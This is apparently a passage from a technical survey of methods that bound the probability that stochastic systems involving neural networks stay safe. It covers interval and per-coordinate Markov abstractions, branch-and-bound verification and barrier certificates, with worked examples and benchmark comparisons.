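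The loss is small in the first example of a transition interval, x' = 0.5x + v, where the noise v has a standard deviation of 0.5. Without noise, the region [0, 1] maps to [0, 0.5]. Adding v moves all of [0, 0.5] into the target [1, 2] if v is between 1 and 1.5, which has probability 0.0214. It moves at least one point there if v is between 0.5 and 2, which has probability 0.1586. The resulting interval, [0.0214, 0.1586], is only slightly wider than the exact one, [0.0227, 0.1573].

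Each of these bounds needs only three noise cells, one for the useful range and one for the values on each side of it. Skovbekk and colleagues show that three intervals per coordinate are enough when the noise in each coordinate is independent and pushes the next state steadily in one direction, provided that the image has no gaps. They also give the cut points for multiplicative noise. If f(x) ranges from C to D, the target runs from A to B, and all four numbers are positive, then a noise factor between A/C and B/D always hits the target, and one between A/D and B/C can hit it. The best cells differ for each pair of region and target. Noise that passes through a network does not in general have such simple cut points, so a fixed grid of cells is the practical choice.

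The loss is much larger when the network stretches the region. If the image without noise is wider than the target, no noise value can move all of it inside, so the lower bound is zero however fine the cells are. In the worked network, the enclosure of the unit square is 1.25 wide, so the lower bound on staying in the square is zero, compared with 0.144 from the Gaussian formula and the hull. Halving the sides of every region does not help if the network still stretches the smaller regions, because the targets shrink too.

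A system can have both noise w that passes through the network and additive Gaussian noise v, so that x' = f(x, w) + v. Only w then has to be divided into cells. When w lies in a cell c, the mean of the next state lies in the enclosure of R(q, c), so the 2022 bounds apply to each cell. Multiplying each cell's lower bound by P(c) and adding the results gives a sound lower bound for the transition. This bound is usually positive even when the network stretches the region. The upper bound works the same way.

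Skovbekk and colleagues tested the sums on systems with known equations or a Gaussian process model, none of which was a neural network. For a linear system with truncated Gaussian noise, they compared their method with one designed for such systems. The guaranteed probabilities differed by 0.0008 on average and by at most 0.02, and the computation took about 90 seconds. A two-dimensional system with random factors between 0.9 and 1.1 took two minutes, and a nonlinear oscillator took 4.5 hours. They also verified a turning vehicle whose noise came from two separate intervals, −0.05 to −0.01 and 0 to 0.04.

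### The dimension of the noise

The Gaussian formula handles one coordinate at a time, so it can't be used when a network mixes the noise coordinates. Cutting each of d noise coordinates into m pieces gives mᵈ cells, and the image of each cell must be computed for every region and action.

Gracia and Lahijanian tested a heating system with two, three and four rooms, multiplicative noise and a fixed controller. The cell counts match four pieces per room plus one outer cell, which covers all the noise outside a large box. The image of an outer cell is usually unbounded, so the cell adds nothing to the lower bounds and its full probability to every upper bound. The last column gives the average gap between the lower and upper bounds on the probability of success in the interval model.

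| Rooms | Regions | Noise cells | Images | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 144 | 17 | 2,448 | 0.031 |
| 3 | 1,728 | 65 | 112,320 | 0.066 |
| 4 | 20,736 | 257 | 5,329,152 | 0.150 |

The gap grows even though the number of pieces per room stays the same. One likely reason is that an image must fit inside the target in every coordinate, which becomes harder with each added room.

Using more noise cells can greatly reduce the average gap. For a three-dimensional vehicle with random friction and a random turning rate, going from 37 to 101 cells reduced it from 0.885 to 0.497, but the time to build the model rose from 2.8 to 6.6 minutes.

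### One network with a random input

A simpler problem, without regions or time steps, is to bound the probability that a single network's output is safe when its input is random. The input corresponds to the noise, and the safe set corresponds to the target. The lower bound is the total probability of the input boxes that linear bounds prove safe. The upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of the boxes they prove unsafe.

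Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024) refine the boxes with the algorithm PV in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*. PV starts with one box that covers all inputs. In each round it takes the undecided boxes with the highest probability and bounds the network on them with CROWN. It then adds the probabilities of the decided boxes to the two totals and splits those still undecided. The interval is valid after every round.

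For example, let the input of the worked network be uniform on the unit square, and call an output safe if f₁ ≥ 0.5. Ties have probability zero. Cutting the square into quarters proves the two right-hand quarters safe and leaves the other two undecided, so the probability of a safe output lies in [0.5, 1]. Cutting each undecided quarter into four gives eight smaller squares. One is safe, four are unsafe and three remain undecided, which narrows the interval to [0.5625, 0.75]. The exact probability is 0.625.

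PV needs a closed-form expression for the probability of a box. For correlated Gaussian inputs, Boetius and colleagues put a linear layer before the network to turn independent inputs into correlated ones. They handle unbounded inputs by splitting their range at zero and then at points progressively farther out. In a robustness study on ACAS Xu, a set of networks for aircraft collision avoidance, PV took 21 seconds on average, while an earlier tool took 33 minutes on more powerful hardware. The proofs do not cover rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic.

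### Splitting on neurons

For inputs as large as images, *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) branches on unstable ReLU neurons instead of splitting boxes. Branching again gives one case where the neuron's input z is at least 0 and one where it is negative, but now each case also needs a probability.

For a case with z ≥ 0, linear bounds give functions z_low and z_up around z, and f_low and f_up around the output f. If the safe outputs are those with f > 0, then

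Pr(f_low > 0 and z_low ≥ 0) ≤ Pr(f > 0 and z ≥ 0) ≤ Pr(f_up > 0 and z_up ≥ 0).

The first inequality holds because z_low ≥ 0 implies z ≥ 0. The input then belongs to this case, so the bound f_low is valid for it and f is positive. The second inequality holds because f and z never exceed their upper bounds. Adding the lower and upper bounds over all cases gives an interval for the whole network. When a case has no unstable neurons left, its two bounds are equal, so the method finishes after finitely many splits.

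In the worked network, one split on h₁ gives the exact probability of safety. Safe inputs with x₁ ≥ x₂ have probability 0.375 and the other safe inputs have probability 0.25, for a total of 0.625. No finite number of boxes could establish this exact value, because part of the safety boundary is diagonal.

Wang and Tsiotras give two ways to choose which neuron to split. The first goes through the layers in order, so that the linear bounds on the next neuron's input are already exact. The second prioritizes neurons whose split should improve the output bound most, but skips those whose sign is too uncertain under the linear bounds.

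They compared both versions with PV on an RTX 4090 graphics processor, allowing up to two minutes per problem. Each problem is to determine whether the output is safe with probability at least 0.95. The table gives the share of problems each method decided and, in brackets, the average time in seconds, including failed attempts.

| Networks | Inputs | PV | BaB-prob, layer order | BaB-prob, best estimate |
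|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 6 layers of 256 neurons | 784 | 23% (92) | 100% (6) | 87% (34) |
| Digits, 10 layers of 1,024 neurons | 784 | 7% (112) | 57% (65) | 20% (103) |
| Photographs, 3 convolutional layers of 16 channels | 3,072 | 3% (116) | 60% (56) | 90% (28) |
| Control tasks | 2–5 | 92% (20) | 100% (9) | 100% (13) |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 92% (15) | 48% (64) | 48% (66) |

Splitting on neurons works far better for images, but neither approach is always better when there are few inputs. The paper reports no interval widths because BaB-prob stops as soon as its interval lies entirely on one side of 0.95.

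The bounds are guaranteed in theory but only statistical in the experiments, because the probabilities are Gaussian integrals over polytopes, which have no closed formula. Wang and Tsiotras estimate each probability from 100,000 random samples. They report a confidence above 99.99 per cent for more than 99.5 per cent of the decided problems. Their confidence formula does not account for the program checking its estimates repeatedly and stopping when they look good enough, so the true confidence may be lower. The method also requires bounded inputs, so Gaussian noise has to be truncated. If the truncation keeps a ball that holds 99.7 per cent of the probability, a bound of 0.95 for the truncated noise guarantees only 0.947 for the full Gaussian.

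### Boxes chosen by regression trees

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, use boxes again but choose the cuts more carefully. Their "probabilistic hull" is a box of inputs whose probability is easy to compute, not a hull of outputs like the convex hull of the corner boxes.

Their method takes the undecided box with the highest probability and runs the network on random points inside it. If it finds both safe and unsafe points, it samples again and mostly keeps points whose outputs are close to the safety boundary. It then fits a regression tree, which cuts the box repeatedly so that the outputs vary little within each piece. A penalty favours cuts across long sides, to avoid thin slices. CROWN then checks each piece as a new box. The samples affect only where the cuts fall, so a poor sample makes the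 method slower but not unsound.

Li and colleagues compared the method with ProbStar, a tool that tracks the linear pieces of ReLU networks, and with plain halving of the longest side. The lander network controls a rocket stage and has five hidden layers of 20 neurons. The ACAS Xu networks have six layers of 50 neurons, and the tanh networks are trained to imitate the ACAS Xu networks. The table gives the range of results for each group, with parallel computation.

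| Networks | Inputs | Method | Interval width | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, nine networks | 5 | Regression trees | 0.015–0.076 | 47–386 |
| | | ProbStar | 0.046–0.120 | 145–747 |
| Rocket lander, four tests | 9 | Regression trees | 0.079–0.652 | 13–34 |
| | | ProbStar | 0.357–0.832 | 117–225 |
| Tanh, nine networks | 5 | Regression trees | 0.014–0.078 | 60–1,339 |
| | | Longest side | 0.016–0.232 | 1,020–1,800 |

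ProbStar ran in parallel only on the CPU, while the new method used a GPU. Without parallel computation, the new method was still 2 to 23 times faster on ACAS Xu. Its intervals there were narrower entirely because of better lower bounds, since ProbStar's upper bounds were as good or slightly better on all nine networks. Both tools give sound bounds, so one could keep the better bound from each, which would narrow the interval for one network from 0.068 to 0.056.

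Plain halving did not finish within two hours on any of the nine original ACAS Xu networks. Li and colleagues present it as the method of Boetius and colleagues, but the PV experiments used estimates of the gain to choose which side to cut, so this result is weak evidence about PV's best performance. Li and colleagues also tuned their settings on one test network from each of the two main benchmarks, which may make their method look somewhat faster or tighter than it would be on new networks.

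The lander's wide intervals show the effect of dimension. The method stops when no undecided box has a probability above 0.001, so a width of 0.652 means at least 652 boxes remain undecided. With nine inputs, the safety boundary is an eight-dimensional surface, and the number of small boxes needed to cover it grows exponentially with the dimension. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limit. An interval Markov model would multiply the work because it needs probabilities for every region, action and target. Even at 47 seconds each, the fastest time on ACAS Xu, 10,000 regions would take more than five days for one action and one target.

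## Finite models tighter than plain intervals, 2024 to 2026

In an interval Markov model, the adversary can pick any transition probabilities within their intervals that sum to 1. The real system has less freedom because all its transition probabilities come from one starting point, and there may be no point that produces the adversary's combination.

Plain intervals give a loose bound for the worked network. Suppose the safe set is [−1, 2] × [−1, 2], divided into nine unit squares, the system starts in the middle square, and the goal is the middle row, [−1, 2] × [0, 1]. With intervals from the bounding box, the lower bounds for the row's three squares are 0.002, 0.091 and 0.007. The other intervals are wide enough to take the remaining probability, so the adversary can reduce the probability of reaching the row in one step to the sum of these bounds, 0.100. This combines a first output of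 1.25 for the left and middle squares with a first output of 0 for the right one. Yet any single output in the box reaches the row with a probability of at least 0.282, and the network's true outputs do so with at least 0.466.

### One set of intervals per coordinate

Mathiesen and colleagues remove much of this freedom with a model they call an orthogonally decoupled IMDP, or odIMDP. For each region and action, it stores intervals for each coordinate separately. In the worked example these are:

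| Next value lies in | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| [−1, 0] | [0.006, 0.477] | [0.023, 0.625] |
| [0, 1] | [0.302, 0.683] | [0.302, 0.683] |
| [1, 2] | [0.023, 0.625] | [0.006, 0.477] |
| Outside [−1, 2] | [0.003, 0.067] | [0.003, 0.067] |

The adversary picks one distribution per column, and the probability of a square is the product of the two entries. The adversary can no longer keep the first coordinate out of all three squares of the row, because that coordinate stays between −1 and 2 with probability at least 0.933. The worst-case probability is therefore 0.933 × 0.302 = 0.282, the exact minimum for the bounding box.

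Multiplying the intervals first and then letting the adversary choose a distribution is not equivalent to letting it choose one in each coordinate and then multiplying. The paper's counterexample has four states, from two coordinates with two values each. The upper bounds for the first state are 0.5 in the vertical coordinate and 0.8 in the horizontal one, so the multiplied upper bound is 0.4. The distribution (0.4, 0.3, 0.08, 0.22) respects all the multiplied intervals. But a probability of 0.4 for the first state forces the vertical distribution to be (0.5, 0.5). The last state then needs a horizontal probability of 0.22/0.5 = 0.44, which exceeds the upper bound of 0.4. No choice of coordinate intervals would allow this distribution, because a product distribution on a two-by-two grid must have equal products along its diagonals, and here they are 0.088 and 0.024.

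The new model also takes far less memory. With |S| regions, |A| actions and n coordinates cut into equally many pieces, an ordinary interval model stores 2|S|²|A| numbers and the per-coordinate model stores

2n|S||A| × |S|^(1/n).

With seven actions and 10,000 regions in two dimensions, that is 28 million numbers instead of 1.4 billion. In five dimensions with ten pieces per side, the count falls by a factor of 2,000.

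Finding the worst case becomes harder, because the adversary now minimises an expression in which its choices multiply each other. Mathiesen and colleagues call solving this problem exactly and efficiently an open problem, and they compute a lower bound on it one coordinate at a time. In two dimensions, let p(i, j) be the value from the previous round when the first coordinate lands in interval i and the second in interval j. For each i, they compute

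W(i) = min over feasible γ₂ of Σ over j of γ₂(j) p(i, j),

and then the minimum over feasible γ₁ of Σ γ₁(i) W(i). Each step is the sorting procedure used for ordinary intervals. The result is sound but can be too low, because the adversary may choose a different γ₂ for each i.

For example, suppose each of two coordinates has two intervals, each with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and the value is 1 when both coordinates land in the same-numbered interval and 0 otherwise. The exact minimum over product distributions is 0.48, while the recursion gives 0.40 and multiplied intervals give 0.32. The recursion is never looser than multiplied intervals, because each factor it uses lies in its own interval, so the products lie in the multiplied intervals.

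The order of the coordinates also affects the result. If the second coordinate's intervals in this example were [0, 1], the recursion above would give 0, while the opposite order would give the exact answer, 0.4. Mathiesen and colleagues fix one order, but a verifier could try several and keep the highest value in each update, because every order is sound.

### Tests against the 2022 method

Mathiesen and colleagues compared the two models on ten systems, with a horizon of ten steps. Two of the systems involve neural networks. One is a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons that imitates a cartpole. It uses 192,000 regions, and the task is to keep position, angle and speed within limits. The other is the three-dimensional car of Reed and colleagues, learned with a deep kernel, on a grid of 25,600 regions. The averages are over regions.

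| | Cartpole: per coordinate | Cartpole: 2022 | Car: per coordinate | Car: 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds to build | 236 | 42,326 | 14 | 337 |
| Seconds to solve | 551 | 3.8 | 20 | 31 |
| Memory, MB | 611 | 1,591 | 352 | 14,266 |
| Mean lower bound | 0.004 | 0.000 | 0.362 | 0.216 |
| Mean gap between bounds | 0.763 | 0.718 | 0.346 | 0.505 |

The car is the clear success. The new model needed a fortieth of the memory, and in one region it raised the guarantee by 0.84. (Both models use the variance rule that can make some upper bounds too low.)

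On the cartpole, the new model was much faster overall, but its lower bounds averaged close to zero. The regions were 3.4 units wide in both speeds, more than ten standard deviations of the noise, so wide intervals were unavoidable. The allowed speeds also run up to 34 in each direction, and probably no strategy could keep the pole within its limits from many of them, so even exact bounds would have a low average. The new model's lower bound was at least as high as the other model's in every region, and up to 0.41 higher. Its larger gap between upper and lower bounds does not mean that it was looser, because each model's upper bounds apply to its own strategy.

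Solving the new model took 551 seconds, compared with 3.8 for the ordinary one, although in theory each round takes slightly less work in the new model. The ordinary model was probably faster because it is sparse. The software must have skipped its many transitions with an upper bound of zero, since a full table of intervals would fill more than a terabyte, whereas the new model's recursion runs through every combination of coordinates.

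In the paper, "the 2022 method" means only the bounding-box rule, but Adams and colleagues also used the convex hull to raise the lower bounds of nearby targets. A per-coordinate model cannot do this, since the hull and its bounding box have the same range in each coordinate. In the worked example, the hull gives a lower bound of 0.144 for staying in the starting square, and the new model gives 0.091. The theorem that the new model is never looser applies only to comparisons with intervals computed as products over the same coordinate ranges. On a two-dimensional robot, IMPaCT, a tool that optimises the transition probabilities directly, had a slightly higher mean lower bound than the new model, 0.890 against 0.889.

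The largest tests used linear systems in six and seven dimensions, which had to stay in a box of side 2. The mean lower bounds on the probability of staying there were 0.958 and 0.952, respectively. The seven-dimensional model has about 2.1 million regions and took 2.3 GB, while a full table for an ordinary model would take 70 TB. The paper's notation gives the noise a variance of 0.1 in each coordinate, but with that variance the probability of staying in the box for ten steps could not exceed about 0.91 from any starting point. As in the five-dimensional study of 2022, the number is probably the standard deviation.

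In two dimensions, ordinary decision processes sometimes use memory better than interval models. SySCoRe, a tool that builds them, needs many more regions for the same accuracy but stores much less for each. On a parking problem with a horizon of 100 steps, the per-coordinate interval model had a mean error of 0.020 with 36 MB, and SySCoRe had 0.029 with 29 MB. With more memory, SySCoRe was more accurate, reaching an error of 0.006 with 115 MB, while the interval model still had 0.011 with 280 MB.

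The per-coordinate model also needs a complete grid, so it cannot use the selective splitting that reduced the number of states about fivefold in the 2022 car study. The noise must also be independent across coordinates. The rotation from the 2022 method achieves this for Gaussian noise with a fixed covariance. For noise with several peaks, Mathiesen and colleagues build one product model for each Gaussian in a mixture and let the adversary also choose the mixture weights from intervals. Mixtures can approximate any distribution closely, but a guarantee for the real system would have to include the approximation error.

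### Per-coordinate intervals from data

Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, extend this model to systems with unknown equations. The 2025 method based on a Lipschitz constant counted how many enclosures of possible outcomes fell inside each region and how many touched it. The new method makes these counts separately for each coordinate.

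The gain comes mainly from having more samples in each count. If 1,000 samples are spread evenly over five intervals in each of three coordinates, an ordinary model has only eight samples in each of its 125 regions, too few for a useful lower bound. The per-coordinate model has 200 for each interval. It also has fewer bounds that can fail, so each can have a larger share of the allowed error, but this helps less. For the largest test system, the paper's formula implies that about a quarter fewer samples suffice for intervals of the same width.

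The table gives the guaranteed probability of success from the initial state, with 95 per cent confidence. The unicycle has three state variables and 125,000 regions, and the planar robot has four state variables and 810,000 regions.

| Samples per region and action | Unicycle: ordinary | Unicycle: per coordinate | Robot: per coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.268 | 0.502 |
| 5,000 | 0.563 | 0.760 | 0.788 |
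| 25,000 | 0.861 | 0.922 | 0.868 |

The ordinary model for the robot ran out of memory because it needed 80 GB, while the new one took 3.4 GB. But the robot has nine actions, so even 1,000 samples per region and action add up to 7.3 billion transitions, and 25,000 add up to 182 billion. Those samples can come from a simulator but not from a physical robot.

Nazeri and colleagues also prove that independence is necessary, at least for the probabilities on the grid. If two coordinates always land in matching intervals, with probability 0.5 for each match, no product distribution describes them, even if every probability interval is [0, 1]. The coordinate-by-coordinate recursion already lets the second distribution depend on where the first coordinate landed, so it would remain sound for dependent noise if the second set of probability intervals bounded those conditional probabilities.

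A finite sample also never rules out a transition, so every upper bound on a transition probability is positive. As with the shields of Reed and Lahijanian, the adversary can exploit this at every step, so the guaranteed probability of always staying safe is 0 for every controller and any amount of data. Guarantees over a fixed number of steps avoid this problem, and a known limit on the size of the noise can also avoid it.

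### Bounds on groups of regions

Gracia and Lahijanian restrict the adversary's choices in a different way, without requiring independent coordinates. Their example has five equally likely noise cells, and the image for cell cᵢ straddles regions sᵢ and sᵢ₊₁. An adversary limited only by the probability intervals can choose the distribution (1/5, 2/5, 2/5, 0, 0, 0), which never reaches s₅ or s₆. The real system must reach one of them with probability at least 1/5, because the whole image for c₅ lies in their union.

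A multi-interval model adds transition intervals for groups of regions, computed by counting cells in the same way. An earlier version allowed only groups that do not overlap. With the pairs {s₁, s₂}, {s₃, s₄} and {s₅, s₆}, that version excludes the distribution above but admits (0, 2/5, 2/5, 0, 0, 1/5), which gives s₄ and s₅ zero probability even though the image for c₄ always lands in one of them. Allowing overlapping pairs excludes this distribution too.

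Even the overlapping pairs admit impossible distributions, such as (1/5, 1/5, 2/5, 0, 1/5, 0), which puts 4/5 of the probability in the first three regions, though only three of the five cells can lead there. Adding another group would exclude this distribution, but there are exponentially many possible groups, and each one adds a constraint to the linear program that replaces the sorting procedure.

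The set-valued model needs no choice of groups. It keeps each noise cell's probability P(c) as an exact number and lists the regions that the cell's image touches. The adversary only decides where the probability of each cell goes within its list. Its best choice is always the region with the lowest value, so an update is

pₖ₊₁(q) = max over a of Σ over c of P(c) × (min of pₖ(q') over the regions q' touched by the image for c).

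This takes neither sorting nor linear programming. If the six regions of the example have values 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the worst cases are:

| Model | Worst-case value |
|---|---|
| Separate intervals | 0.24 |
| With non-overlapping pairs | 0.36 |
| With overlapping pairs | 0.36 |
| Set-valued | 0.40 |

The set-valued model is at least as tight as any multi-interval model with the same regions and cells. If the image for a cell c lies inside a group of regions, every region on the list for c belongs to that group, so all of P(c) goes to the group, and if the image misses the group, none of it does. Adding over the cells therefore puts the group's probability between its two bounds, whatever the adversary chooses. This holds for every group, so the multi-interval model allows every distribution that the set-valued model allows.

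Some impossible combinations remain, because the adversary may assume a starting point at the left edge of the region for one noise cell and at the right edge for another.

The set-valued model had the smallest gap between the bounds in every experiment. None of the experiments used a neural network. The times below include both building and solving the models.

| System | Model | Average gap | Minutes | Memory, GB |
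|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-D vehicle, 5,626 regions | Separate intervals | 0.048 | 19 | 0.58 |
| | Multi-interval | 0.023 | 68 | 0.86 |
| | Set-valued | 0.020 | 5 | 0.21 |
| 3-D vehicle, 101 noise cells | Separate intervals | 0.497 | 13 | 0.55 |
| | Multi-interval | – | over 360 | 1.87 |
| | Set-valued | 0.260 | 28 | 0.96 |
| Heating, four rooms | Separate intervals | 0.150 | 2 | 0.20 |
| | Multi-interval | 0.102 | 149 | 0.83 |
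| | Set-valued | 0.021 | 7 | 0.54 |

The heating results are the most striking: from two rooms to four, the gap grows about fivefold with plain intervals but only from 0.013 to 0.021 in the set-valued model. But the set-valued model's lists get longer with each dimension, because images touch more regions and overlap more, so its memory advantage disappears. All the programs ran in MATLAB on one processor thread. Optimised software exists for plain interval models but not yet for the others, so the times show the relative amount of work rather than what a user would see with the best tools.

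Even the best model gave a conservative bound for the three-dimensional vehicle. With 101 noise cells, its lower bound on the probability of success averaged 0.707 over a random selection of regions, while the same controller succeeded in 91 per cent of simulations.

For a network, this model benefits from the convex hull in a way that the per-coordinate model does not. It lists only the regions that the enclosure touches, and the hull can miss regions that its bounding box touches. With additive Gaussian noise, however, the per-coordinate model uses a closed formula and needs no noise cells. Gracia and Lahijanian do not test the two models against each other.

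### Sets of control inputs

*Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (Riccardi, Badings and colleagues, 2026) lets each action stand for a ball of control inputs, such as all steering and speed commands close to a given one, instead of the single controller or control input used in the models so far. The transition intervals must then hold for every input in the ball as well as every state in the region. For a network that takes the control input as an argument, this only requires running the linear relaxation on a larger box.

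The computed strategy assigns a set of permitted inputs to each region, and the guarantee covers any way of choosing among them. While the system runs, an optimiser can pick the permitted input that uses the least energy. If it fails to find a solution, any permitted input preserves the guarantee, so the optimiser needs no verification. Allowing a set of inputs makes the intervals wider. Riccardi and colleagues report better control performance than with a single strategy, but slightly lower guarantees.

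### Barrier functions

The main alternative does without transition probabilities between regions. A barrier function B assigns a number to each state, roughly a measure of danger, and has to satisfy four conditions:

- B(x) ≥ 0 everywhere,
- B(x) ≥ 1 in the unsafe set,
- B(x) ≤ γ in the initial set,
- the expected value of B after one step is at most B(x) + β from every safe state x.

The probability of staying safe for H steps is then at least 1 − (γ + βH). If we stop the process when it first becomes unsafe, the expected value of B starts at no more than γ and grows by at most β per step, so it ends at no more than γ + βH. Since B is never negative and ends at 1 or more on every unsafe path, the probability of an unsafe path is also at most γ + βH.

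In the earlier example, x' = 0.5x + v, the noise has standard deviation 0.5, the system starts at 0, and the unsafe set is |x| ≥ 3. With B(x) = x²/9, the expected value of B rises by at most 0.25/9 = 0.028 per step, so the guaranteed probability of staying safe for ten steps is 0.72. With B(x) = x⁴/81, the largest rise is 0.0028 and the guaranteed probability is 0.97. The true probability is above 0.9999. The proofs take a few lines and need no grid, but the bound depends heavily on the choice of B. It also falls steadily as the horizon grows, reaching zero after 360 steps even with the second function.

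In their 2022 paper, Mathiesen and colleagues use a neural network with three hidden layers of 128 neurons as the barrier function B. CROWN checks the conditions on each region of a partition. For the last condition, it bounds B after one step by a function that is linear in the state and the noise, which makes its expected value easy to compute. If the dynamics are also a network, they become the first layers of a longer one. This check still uses a grid, but the work grows with the number of regions and noise cells instead of the number of pairs of regions, and the program can discard regions that clearly satisfy a condition.

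The networks were compared with polynomials that a standard optimisation method can prove non-negative by writing them as sums of squares. On a two-dimensional polynomial system, the best polynomial guaranteed safety with a probability of 0.681, and the network guaranteed it with 0.992. On a three-dimensional car model, the polynomials gave 0 or no result, and the network gave 0.870. On a linear system, both gave more than 0.999, but the polynomials took minutes and the network took a few hours, mostly because of training.

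The recursion for finite models explains why barrier functions tend to give weaker guarantees. If pₖ(q) is the lower bound for k remaining steps, then 1 − pₖ(q) is also a measure of danger, and by construction the expected value of 1 − pₖ₋₁ after one step is no higher than 1 − pₖ(q). A finite model computes a separate certificate for each number of remaining steps and needs no β. A barrier function uses the same certificate for all steps and applies β, the largest increase found at any state, to every state. The odIMDP paper and Gracia and Lahijanian both describe barrier functions as more conservative, though neither tests this experimentally.

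A barrier function also gives one number for the whole initial set, while a finite model gives bounds for every region and finds a strategy. If training fails, it is unclear whether the system is unsafe or the network was just poorly trained.

Newer certificates remove some of these restrictions. *Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) covers continuous-time systems that must reach a goal without entering an unsafe set. Its certificate V is never negative, is at most 1 at the start and is at least β in the unsafe set (here β is a level, not a rate). The expected value of V falls everywhere outside the goal and the unsafe set. The system then reaches the goal safely with probability at least 1 − 1/β over an unlimited horizon, so a guarantee of 0.95 requires β = 20.

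Kong and colleagues train a network on bounds that hold over whole regions. When the training loss reaches zero, the conditions hold everywhere, so no separate check is necessary afterwards. The same procedure can train a controller together with its certificate. It works in up to about five dimensions, beyond which there are too many regions.

When the state has at least ten dimensions, they replace the regions with random samples of the state. The conditions are then guaranteed, with high confidence, to hold except on a small set of states. The proof that the probability of success is at least 1 − 1/β requires the conditions to hold everywhere outside the goal. The samples cannot establish that the conditions hold on the small set, so they do not prove this bound.
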